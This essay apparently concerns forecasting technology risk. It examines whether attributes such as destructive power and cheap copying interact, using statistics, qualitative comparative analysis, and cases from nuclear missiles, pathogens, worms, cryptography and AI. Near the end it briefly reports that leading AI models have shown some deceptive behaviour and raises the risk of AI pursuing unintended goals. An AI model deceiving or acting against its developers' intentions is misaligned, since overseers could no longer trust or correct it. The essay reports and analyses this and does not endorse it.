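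A forecaster could easily miss this interaction in a composite. Suppose one donor has large units and experienced builders, and another has small units and inexperienced builders. Together they suggest that large units are cheaper, but neither includes the risky combination of large units and inexperienced builders. The evidence is limited because experience grows over a technology's lifetime, unlike the fixed attributes in most composites, and because other things change at the same time. Offshore wind farms, for example, have moved into deeper water and further from shore. Pratama and colleagues show that a model based on experience alone makes offshore wind appear slightly more expensive as builders gain experience, even though larger turbines have reduced costs substantially.

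### Interdependent components in patents

People sometimes use patent research as evidence that technologies are full of interactions. Fleming and Sorenson (2001), in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System*, treated each invention as a combination of components, which they identified from the US patent office's detailed subclasses. They counted a subclass as easy to combine if earlier inventors had combined it with many others, relative to the number of patents in it. Inventions made from hard-to-combine subclasses scored high on interdependence. They measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it.

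Among about 17,000 American patents granted in 1990, those with moderately interdependent components tended to be cited most. One explanation is that inventors discover little by combining components that don't affect each other, but have difficulty getting highly interdependent components right because changing one disrupts the others.

But components are parts of an invention, while attributes are measured properties of the whole. A car's engine and gearbox are components, and its price and top speed are attributes. The engine and gearbox have to suit each other, but a forecaster can't infer from this whether a lower price increases sales more when the car is fast. The effects of attributes on adoption could add up or interact whether a technology has one part or thousands of interdependent parts.

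If a forecaster used interdependence itself as an attribute, its relationship to the outcome would be curved, so a composite that averaged inventions with very low and very high interdependence would probably give too low a forecast for an intermediate one. The study's measure of interdependence is indirect. Inventors may have rarely combined two subclasses because they saw no reason to, which would make the components appear more interdependent than they are.

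### Nuclear warheads on long-range missiles

The combination of long-range rockets and nuclear weapons looks much more like the one that worries critics of composites. The German V-2 rocket of 1944 carried about a tonne of explosive roughly 300 km. Germany fired some 3,000 V-2s at cities and killed several thousand people, but the rocket was very expensive for the damage it did. The atomic bombs of 1945 were far more destructive, but they were carried by bombers that took hours to arrive and that defenders could try to shoot down.

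Part of the interaction between missiles and nuclear warheads is physical. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows with the cube root of its energy, so a million times the energy gives a hundred times the radius. That radius is about 70 metres for one tonne of explosive and 7 km for a one-megaton bomb. A missile that misses by 3 km can still destroy its target if it carries the larger warhead. In 1954 a committee chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann advised the US Air Force that lighter hydrogen bombs would allow it to relax the accuracy required of its planned Atlas missile from about 1,500 feet to two or three nautical miles. The looser requirement made an intercontinental missile much easier to build.

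The combination's effect on the danger of war depended on a third attribute, whether the missiles could survive an attack. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that having nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack, because a surprise strike might destroy them before anyone could use them. Missiles cut the warning time from hours to about half an hour, and the earliest ones stood at exposed sites. This gave each side a reason to strike first, partly out of fear that the other would. Submarines offered a solution because an enemy would have to find them before it could destroy their missiles. The USS *George Washington* began the first Polaris patrol in November 1960, carrying 16 missiles.

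The table shows how missile survival and destructive power interact. It gives the number of deaths a hypothetical country with 100 missiles could cause in retaliation after a surprise attack. The figures use two deaths per conventional missile, roughly the V-2's average, and an invented 100,000 per nuclear missile.

| | 95 missiles destroyed | 5 missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional warheads | 10 | 190 |
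| Nuclear warheads | 500,000 | 9.5 million |

Taking logarithms would make these figures additive, but the attacker's decision would still not be additive. If the attacker's leaders would accept up to 1 million deaths, only the bottom right combination would deter them, and knowing that the other three would not deter them would not help a forecaster predict this.

Putting nuclear missiles on submarines made a new kind of retaliation possible, and governments valued it. Britain and France later put their own missiles on submarines. It is much harder to show that secure retaliation made anyone less likely to strike first, because no nuclear war occurred in the 1950s, when both superpowers relied mainly on bombers, and none has occurred since. The claim about incentives therefore rests on reasoning about what leaders would have done, supported by what some of them said.

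In hindsight, the submarines also look safer than they were. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argued that American forces were often able to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Dividing the period into a dangerous phase, when missiles were exposed, and a stable one, when they were hidden, therefore fits the American side better than the Soviet side. The case is also memorable because combining nuclear missiles with submarines mattered so much. The United States also put nuclear explosives in artillery shells, depth charges and air-to-air missiles, but few people cite those as combinations that transformed the risk of war. A fair estimate of how often attributes interact would have to include them.

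The outcome was not obvious beforehand either. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told a Senate committee that an accurate intercontinental rocket with an atomic warhead would be impossible for many years. Within months, the strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the United States should first make sure it could retaliate after an atomic attack. Brodie reasoned from what the bomb could do and what an attacker would fear, since he had no record of secure nuclear retaliation to average.

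## Whether a few dozen cases can reveal an interaction

The history of nuclear missiles covers one combination of attributes. To learn from a donor pool which attributes interact, a forecaster needs several technologies with each combination and several without it. A pool of a few dozen is usually too small to provide them. This shortage weakens claims that an interaction exists as well as claims that there is none.

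### Counting combinations

Suppose a forecaster scores 30 technologies on six yes-or-no attributes. The attributes can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so even if every technology had a different combination, 34 combinations would have no example. If every combination were equally likely, some technologies would share a combination, and about 40 combinations would have no example on average.

The task is easier if attributes interact only in pairs. Six attributes form 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, so 30 technologies provide an average of 7.5 examples of each combination. A regression that includes every pair needs 22 coefficients: a constant, six for the single attributes and 15 for the pairs. That leaves eight degrees of freedom for estimating how much outcomes vary by chance. Adding the 20 three-way interactions would bring the total to 42 coefficients, more than the number of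 technologies, so many different sets of coefficients would fit the 30 outcomes perfectly.

The average of 7.5 is also misleading for rare attributes. If one technology in five is highly destructive, one in five is cheap to copy, and the two attributes are independent, we would expect 1.2 technologies out of 30 to have both. The chance that none does is 29%, and it is higher if destructive technologies tend to be expensive to copy.

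When one of the four combinations is empty, a larger sample of the other three doesn't help estimate the interaction. In the earlier two-by-two table, a thousand technologies in each of the three known cells would make the additive forecast of 25 very precise but still leave the interaction unknown.

### Sixteen times the sample

Even a pool that fills all four cells equally gives an imprecise estimate of the interaction. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. Let N be the number of cases and σ the standard deviation of outcomes within a cell. A main effect is the difference between the averages of two halves of the sample, so its standard error is

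√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

An interaction is a difference between two differences, and each of the four averages in it comes from only a quarter of the sample. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large.

Gelman assumes by default that an interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, a treatment with an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in another has a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. The median effects in Li's engineering experiments had the same ratio, if we define interactions the same way. The interaction also has twice the standard error of the main effect, so its ratio of effect to error is a quarter as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect takes 4² = 16 times as many cases. It takes four times as many if the interaction is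 as large as the main effect, and the same number if it is twice as large.

With 32 technologies, eight in each cell, the standard errors are 0.35σ for a main effect and 0.71σ for an interaction. An effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, which is about σ for the main effect and 2σ for the interaction. If the main effect is σ and the interaction is half of that, the forecaster has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction and would need 512 technologies to raise the chance to 80%. Gelman also calculates that when such a weak test gives a significant result, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

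### Why historical data are worse than experiments

Historical technologies are spread unevenly across the four cells of a two-by-two table. McClelland and Judd (1993), in *Statistical Difficulties of Detecting Interactions and Moderator Effects*, asked why psychologists often find interactions in experiments but seldom in field studies, where researchers observe people as they are. They simulated 100 studies of each kind, using the same rule for the outcome, the same amount of random error and 100 observations per study. In the experiments, both variables were always −1 or 1, their extreme values, with a quarter of the observations at each combination. In the field studies, most values were near the middle. The usual test detected the interaction in 74% of the experiments but only 9% of the field studies.

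A test for an interaction relies on variation in the product of the two variables that the variables themselves do not explain. When the variables are independent, this variation equals the product of their variances. Each variance in the simulated field studies was about a quarter of its value in the experiments. A field study therefore needed about four times as many observations to estimate a main effect equally well, but at least 16 times as many for the interaction. The exact figure was 19, partly because of chance correlations in the samples.

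McClelland and Judd also examined data on the factors that put 1,646 adolescents at risk of problem behaviour and the factors that protected them. The interaction was about as strong as the theory allowed, since risk had almost no effect on the best protected adolescents. Yet adding it to the model removed only 1% of the remaining error. They calculate that it would have removed about 22% if the sample had been divided equally among the four extreme combinations of risk and protection, and that 65 adolescents divided in this way would have given as precise an estimate as the actual sample. No adolescent in the data had the highest score on both scales. McClelland and Judd point out that a model's most interesting predictions may concern cases that are rare or do not exist.

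They suggest seeking out extreme cases, and a forecaster could do the same when choosing donors. Turning detailed scores into "high" and "low" is no substitute, because calling a moderately destructive technology "high" does not make it more destructive. Rough scoring also obscures interactions more than main effects. If 70% of the variation in each of two independent scores is real and the rest is error, only 49% of the variation in their product is real when each score is measured from its average.

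A negative correlation between destructive power and cheapness can also make an interaction impossible to identify. Suppose every donor lies on the line between nuclear weapons at (1, 0) and software at (0, 1). A technology with destructive power x then has a cheapness of 1 − x, and their product is x − x², so a regression could not distinguish an interaction from a curved effect of destructive power alone.

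### The value of a negative result

A forecaster who tests for an interaction and finds none learns little if the test would probably have missed one. Suppose the starting probability of an interaction is 33%, the earlier rate for pairs of attributes that both matter, and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Chance of detecting a real interaction | Probability after a negative result | Probability after a positive result |
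|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 50% |
| 80% | 9% | 89% |

A negative result from the weak test lowers the probability by only about one percentage point. If one of the four combinations is empty, no test is possible and the probability stays at 33%. Aguinis and Pierce conclude that researchers who study organisations may have wrongly discarded many proposed interactions because their tests had so little power.

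A small pool also makes it hard for critics of composites to show that attributes interact. If they test all 15 pairs of attributes at the 5% level, they have a 54% chance of at least one false positive, assuming the tests are independent and no attributes interact. A significant interaction that nobody predicted is therefore poor evidence against additivity.

### Qualitative comparative analysis

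For small samples, some social scientists use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) instead of regression. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced the method in 1987. QCA looks for combinations of conditions that are sufficient for an outcome, so it allows for interactions. Researchers most often apply it to a few dozen cases.

The researcher first builds a truth table, with one row for each possible combination of conditions. The simplified table below shows whether small groups have used a technology to do harm in many countries at once.

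| Technology | Destructive | Cheap to copy | Weak defences | Widespread harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Junk email | No | Yes | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bomber aircraft | Yes | No | No | No |
| Crossbow | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lock-picking tools | No | No | No | No |
| No case | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| No case | Yes | Yes | No | ? |

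The last two rows are logical remainders, combinations that no case shows. *QCA for Field Research* (2025) regards a truth table as valuable in its own right because it lets the researcher explore how the cases differ. This table shows a forecaster which combinations are missing from the donor pool.

The next step is to simplify the rows that have the outcome. If two of these rows differ in only one condition, that condition is redundant and the researcher drops it (Rohlfing 2015, *Why simulations are appropriate for evaluating Qualitative Comparative Analysis*). For instance, if junk email had also done widespread harm, the first two rows would reduce to "not destructive and cheap to copy", whatever the state of the defences.

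In the table as it stands, only the worm has the outcome, so the result depends on how the researcher treats the remainders. There are three standard options:

- The conservative solution uses only rows with cases. It finds that a technology does widespread harm if it is not destructive, is cheap to copy and faces weak defences.
- The parsimonious solution assumes whatever outcomes for the remainders make the answer shortest. If a destructive technology with the worm's other attributes would also do harm, destructive power is redundant, and cheap copying with weak defences is sufficient.
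- The intermediate solution allows such an assumption only if it agrees with theory. A researcher who expects destructive power to increase harm gets the short answer. One who expects governments to control destructive technologies more tightly, and so prevent the harm, keeps the long one.

Rohlfing points out that even the conservative solution relies on an assumption about unobserved cases. Keeping "not destructive" in the cause implies that a destructive technology with the worm's other attributes would not do widespread harm. So the prediction for the combination that worries critics of composites comes entirely from the researcher's assumptions. Specialists in QCA disagree about which assumptions to permit. Schneider's *Realists and Idealists in QCA* defends a procedure designed to exclude untenable ones, while Cooper and Glaesser's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions,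 and Limited Diversity* argues that the procedure creates problems of its own.

A yes-or-no outcome also doesn't measure the amount of harm, so a computer worm that costs companies billions of dollars and a weapon that kills billions of people would both count as "yes".

### False findings and the reply from case knowledge

One mistake in a small truth table can change the answer. If the researcher wrongly recorded that junk email had done widespread harm, the parsimonious solution would be cheap copying alone. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, warns that exploratory analyses that ignore such errors can be dramatically misleading. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, describes a dilemma in which small data sets lack many combinations, but larger ones are harder to keep free of errors. In simulations with 49 correct observations and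 one wrong one, about 30% of the method's causal claims were false.

QCA can also find patterns in noise. *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (Krogslund, Choi and Poertner, 2015) tested fuzzy-set QCA, a version that lets a case partly meet a condition, by repeating three published analyses with a variable of random numbers added. The random variable became part of a supposedly sufficient combination in 75.2% of the runs for a study of welfare spending in South Korea, 99% for one of trade reform in Latin America and 100% for one of European governments' views on a common foreign policy.

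Combinations with no cases probably explain much of this. The Latin American study had 61 cases. Its seven conditions make 128 possible combinations, and adding the random variable doubled the number to 256. To drop the random variable from a combination, the method needs a matching combination that differs only in that variable, and most of those had no case.

Results also depended on settings whose exact values a researcher could hardly justify. One is the threshold for how consistently cases with a combination must show the outcome before the combination counts as sufficient. In the Latin American study, raising this threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the conditions for rapid reform.

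Ragin and other defenders reply that simulations leave out the researcher's knowledge of the cases. A researcher who knew the countries would not propose random numbers as a cause of trade reform. Rohlfing thinks case knowledge is useful, but answers that if it were good enough to identify every irrelevant condition, the researcher would not need to simplify the truth table. Careful users of QCA also already run a kind of simulation when they test whether a result holds at a different threshold.

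Baumgartner and Thiem, in *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*, criticise both sides. They agree that testing the method requires artificial data, but they find fault with the earlier simulations, partly because critics had counted incomplete answers as failures even when those answers weren't false. Arel-Bundock's simulations allowed for incomplete answers, and the method still produced many false claims.

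A more modest defence is that QCA should not be expected to establish causes on its own. *Common Errors in QCA* (2024), a guide from the QCA community, calls the method descriptive and says users should identify the mechanism before claiming causation. This is sensible advice for forecasters too, but following it means that evidence for an interaction must come mainly from an account of the mechanism, such as Bostrom's account of how many people could act.

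A forecaster who still wants to use the algorithm can shuffle the outcomes among the technologies and see how often the algorithm finds a sufficient combination anyway. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Gibson and Vann, 2016) and *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller, 2017) present methods for judging whether a finding could be due to chance. The table of six technologies would fail such a check because it has only one "yes", and the algorithm would return a sufficient combination whichever technology had it.

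### Forecasting with an assumed interaction

Krogslund and colleagues recommend that QCA users report results for many settings before arguing for one. A forecaster can treat an unknown interaction the same way, by stating how likely different sizes of the interaction are and showing the forecast for each.

In the table with known outcomes of 10, 15 and 20, the forecast for the missing cell is 25 + I, where I is the interaction. Raising attribute A adds 10 when B is low and 10 + I when B is high, so its main effect is 10 + I/2. The table below gives the forecast for several ratios of the interaction to this main effect, along with one forecaster's invented probabilities.

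| Interaction divided by main effect of A | Interaction | Forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −4 | 21 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 31.7 | 25% |
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 60 | 85 | 10% |

The probability-weighted average forecast is 35.3, which is 10.3 above the additive forecast, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the interaction is zero or negative. More than half of the increase comes from the last row, so the average depends heavily on an unlikely case.

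A forecaster can start with the rates in other fields, which suggest that most interactions are modest, and then adjust the probabilities to reflect their beliefs about the mechanism. Someone convinced by Bostrom's argument would move weight towards the bottom of the table, while someone who expects good defences to arrive in time would move it upwards. Both should choose their probabilities before calculating the forecast, because otherwise they could adjust the probabilities to get the answer they wanted.

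A decision often does not require agreement on the interaction's exact size. If a government would pay for new defences whenever the expected outcome exceeded 40, the interaction would have to average more than 15 to justify them. The two sides could then argue about whether an average that large is plausible.

When harm ranges over many powers of ten, the interaction is better stated in base-10 logarithms. In the earlier example of severity and able actors, the forecast was 1 billion units of harm with no interaction on that scale. An interaction of −2 lowers it to 10 million, the assumed limit on total harm, and one of −3.7 lowers it to about 200,000, the forecast from adding the harms directly. Each change of 1 in the interaction changes the forecast tenfold, so a forecaster who reported only one of these forecasts would hide most of the uncertainty.

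A single technology with the missing combination would narrow the range considerably. With ten technologies in each of the three known cells and one in the fourth, the standard error of the interaction is σ√(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/10 + 1), or about 1.14σ. That is too imprecise to detect a modest interaction, but it could rule out a very large one.

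## Whether high destructive power and cheap copying have met before

If some past technology was both highly destructive and cheap to copy, a forecaster could use its history to see what happens when the two attributes occur together. Contagious pathogens, self-spreading malware and strong cryptography are the most plausible candidates. Their usefulness also depends on whether the technology being forecast has both attributes. People who pair the two usually have AI in mind, and it isn't obvious that AI has both.

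### Pathogens

A contagious pathogen comes closest to combining high destructive power with cheap copying. The attacker spends nothing on copying because each infected person produces more of the pathogen. Natural outbreaks show how destructive pathogens can be; the 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people.

Yet individuals and small groups have killed very few people with pathogens. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. These attacks are poor tests of the combination because anthrax does not normally spread between people and salmonella does so far less readily than influenza. Nearly all the victims had to come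 into contact with material the attackers had supplied. A forecaster who scored "biological weapons" as one donor would mix agents that copy themselves after release with agents that don't.

Some states have worked on contagious agents. The Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon, but there is no good evidence that it ever used smallpox in war. One reason for restraint is that a contagious weapon can spread back to the country that released it. Cheap copying therefore raises the harm from an attack but leaves fewer attackers with a reason to carry one out, so the two effects work against each other. This protection is weak against people who don't care whether they survive and people who misjudge how far the agent will spread.

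In 1952 a retired physician, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, made a misjudgement of this kind when he released the myxoma virus to get rid of the rabbits on his walled estate in France. The virus, which does not infect people, escaped, and by 1954 about 90% of the country's wild rabbits had died. In Australia, where the government had released the same virus in 1950, infected rabbits later became less likely to die because the virus grew milder and the survivors bred resistant offspring. The French release is the clearest case of a single person causing enormous destruction with something that copied itself, although people, unlike rabbits, can organise quarantines and develop vaccines.

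### Aum Shinrikyo and the skill to use a weapon

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, willing members and several years to prepare, but its biological weapons failed. According to *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* (2025), an essay on the spread of AI, the cult may have spent millions of dollars on producing anthrax without realising that it was growing a vaccine strain, which is harmless to people. The cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 when it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Sarin does not copy itself, so it could harm only people exposed to what the cult had made.

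*How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* concludes that groups like this have often lacked understanding more than resources. So the skill needed to use a weapon is a third attribute, and it can cancel the effect of the other two. Suppose each technology is scored from 0 to 1 on its destructive ceiling, how cheaply it can be copied and how easy it is to use, and the harm done by small groups is the product of the three scores.

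| | Destructive ceiling | Cheapness of copying | Ease of use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contagious pathogen | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Software | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hand tool | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A forecaster who left out ease of use would think the pathogen filled the missing cell. Since small groups had done no harm with it, the forecaster would conclude that destructive power and cheap copying don't interact. Matching on the product of those two attributes wouldn't help, because it would give the pathogen all the weight and produce a forecast of 0.

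Scoring ease of use shows the mistake. Each donor's scores for destructive ceiling and ease of use add up to 1, so the scores of any weighted average of the donors also add up to 1. The target's scores add up to 2, so no set of weights that sum to 1 can match it, even if some are negative.

The zeros are an exaggeration, and Aum is only one case. The cult had recruited university-trained scientists, so a general scientific education was evidently not enough, but another group might recruit better scientists or have better luck. Aum's failures show that skill can be the limiting factor, though a forecaster can't use them to estimate how likely the next group is to fail.

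### Worms and the cost of copying a defence

Malware that spreads by itself is also free to copy, but so far even the worst cases have been much less destructive. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first internet worms. It kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected until they became too slow to use. By the usual estimate, it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Estimates of the damage ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

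NotPetya, in June 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage, a thousand times the highest of those estimates. According to the American and British governments, Russian military hackers aimed it at Ukraine, but it also disabled companies elsewhere, including the shipping firm Maersk and some firms in Russia. It did so much more damage largely because far more of the economy ran on connected computers by then. A forecaster who had scored the most damage a worm could do in 1988 would have needed to revise the score, even though the basic idea of a worm had not changed.

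NotPetya shows how a costly capability can become free for others to use, although it is not an example of harm by a small group, since a state was responsible. The malware relied partly on a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret for its own use. Hackers stole the agency's method of exploiting the flaw and published it, and the NSA could not take it back. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many organisations had not installed it.

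The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use computer worms as an example of successful adaptation in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Software makers paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at distributing patches. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful. For a while attackers had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

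Cheap copying was part of the solution because a patch is software too. Once a company has written one, it can send it to a billion machines at almost no cost, although their owners still have to install it. A vaccine has to be manufactured and delivered dose by dose. Two technologies that are equally cheap to copy could therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on how cheaply people can copy the defence. A forecaster could treat the cost of copying the defence as another attribute, but the small donor pool would then have to cover more combinations.

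### Cryptography

*How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* treats cryptography as a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons. AI and cryptography are both expensive to develop and trivial to copy, and governments have treated both as matters of national security. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000 (about $1 million in today's money) for each of the machines it used to break German codes. For more than thirty years, few organisations could afford the equipment needed to research and use cryptography, which helped the US government keep control of it.

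Academic researchers published powerful new encryption methods in the late 1970s. Anyone could then copy the mathematics, but ordinary computers were too slow to use it conveniently until the early 1990s. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the government tried to stop the spread by imposing export controls, proposing a way for officials to read private messages and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who released encryption software. Protesters printed the code for one algorithm on T-shirts, and by the end of the 1990s the government's attempt had failed.

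So cryptography shows what cheap copying can do to a system of controls, and how running costs can delay a technology's spread even after copying becomes free. It is weak evidence about how cheap copying interacts with high destructive power, because even the worst uses of encryption do limited damage. Criminals use it, but it mainly protects banks, companies and private messages from attack. *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* illustrates this with a hypothetical in which computing power helped codebreakers more than the people they were spying on, and publishing the research would have been a disaster for national security.

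The comparison has become less reassuring since the essay appeared. On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The agency believes that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock later (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). New encryption cannot protect files that somebody has already copied. Whether cryptographic knowledge mostly helps defenders therefore depends on the period, and a forecaster should not score it as a permanent property.

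### The separate costs of an AI model

In the example of a technology as destructive as nuclear weapons and as cheap to copy as software, copying has a single cost. AI has at least four relevant costs: training a model, copying its weights, running it, and reproducing its abilities later. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.

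Training a leading model is expensive and getting more so, but copying it costs almost nothing because the weights are a file that fits on a portable drive. The cost of running it falls in between. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Running it quickly requires loading all of that into the memory of specialised chips, which takes 13 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own such a machine, though cloud companies rent them out. If copying cost means the cost of one more working instance, AI's is well above that of ordinary software. Hardware also limits how many instances a thief can run at once, so a thief could not do everything with a stolen model that its developer can.

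The cost of reproducing a given AI ability falls quickly. *How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* estimates that a dollar buys about three times as much effective computing power for training each year, because chips improve and algorithms need fewer calculations. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years. The essay projects that the biggest companies could afford to train an AI with the skills of a human scientist by the early 2030s, and that the price would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade. These dates could be too late, because the essay uses a deliberately high estimate of the computing power required.

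The same improvements let the richest developers train stronger models, so dangerous abilities should appear at leading companies first. The essay uses the term "nonproliferation window" for the time before others can afford the same abilities, when governments could still act.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give an idea of how long the window has been. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on an index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Several earlier flagship models had also been two to six months behind when they came out.

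Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models lag by about four months on average. It also reports that one open model scored within two points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price, which suggests that running a strong model is becoming cheap as well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

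These figures probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are because, as Raschka notes, those companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. An overall score also doesn't measure how much help a model could give with a particular weapon. The general and cybersecurity figures differ, so the same lag can't be assumed for every ability.

The lags also don't show how long a small group would need to train a comparable model, since large companies trained these models and then gave them away. On the day a model is published, the cost to a small group drops from the price of training it to the price of running it. A single score for copying cost, averaged over the model's lifetime, would hide this drop. It would be better to forecast the harm separately for a model whose developer keeps the weights secure and for the same model after a leak or release.

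### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training another, usually smaller, model on a strong model's answers. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one early project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it.

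Sources disagree about how much this contributes to the short lag. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American developers have borrowed too, by building products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

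The answer affects which past technologies make good donors. If distillation is the main cause, a company could lengthen the lag by restricting who can query its best model, and AI would look more like a technology with a bottleneck. If independent progress matters more, restricting access would make little difference. Either way, distillation is harder than copying a file. Reuters notes that it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do and doesn't remove the need for advanced computing power. It therefore helps a large company much more than it helps a cult.

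### How destructive AI could be

AI's maximum destructive power is harder to score than its costs. A model has no explosive yield, so unless it acts on its own, most of the harm people fear would come through something else, such as a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. In the table of three attributes, AI's effect could appear as a change in another technology's score for ease of use.

*How Powerful AI Gets Cheap* predicts that this will happen with pathogens. Many virologists have dangerous knowledge, but few of them want to kill people, so groups like Aum have lacked expert advice. A capable model could supply it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI may lower some barriers to information, but point out that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills learned by doing. They recommend that governments strengthen controls at those stages, for example by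 screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Suppose 10 million people can run a capable model and one in a million of them would use it to start a pandemic. If advice is all they lack, there are about ten potential attackers. If only one person in 10,000 can also manage the practical work, and skilled people are as willing as anyone else, the expected number falls to 0.001. The two sides could therefore agree about destructive power and copying cost and still differ by a factor of 10,000 in how many attackers they expect. The lower figure is probably too optimistic, because would-be attackers can look for partners with the right skills.

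AI might also cause a catastrophe without a malicious user, if a powerful system pursued goals that its developers never intended. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), call this risk speculative. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the matter, not that the probability is low. By contrast, they think research can't resolve most of the uncertainty about nuclear war, because it comes from unpredictable events.

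A forecaster who accepted this distinction would assign a high probability to no effect and spread the rest over effects that might be very large. The forecast's average could be moderate even though nobody expects a moderate outcome. People who think the danger is real would dispute how much probability to assign to no effect, since Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

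### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Hendrycks and his co-authors are among the most prominent supporters of comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and they also compare it with chemical and biological weapons. They liken advanced AI chips to uranium because both are scarce physical inputs that governments can track. They also propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states discourage one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

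This kind of deterrence requires a small number of rivals who can find each other's projects. It could apply to training the largest models, which takes enormous data centres, but not to a terrorist who has downloaded one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want to keep chips, weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists. The self-replicating pathogens they worry about are closer to combining destructive power with cheap copying than the nuclear weapons in their comparison are.

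Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept part of this argument. Both bombs and large AI models require scarce inputs, and at the time the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But they think the differences matter more. A nuclear power station can run without the steps needed only for bombs, whereas the same AI system might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a poison. Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading.

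Although Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear comparison, they list catastrophic risk among the things that AI and nuclear weapons have in common. Critics of composites have in mind a technology that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody can contain. Klyman and Piliero's reasons for rejecting the comparison are therefore also reasons to expect a strong interaction. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects instead that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the comparison draws too much attention to weapons.

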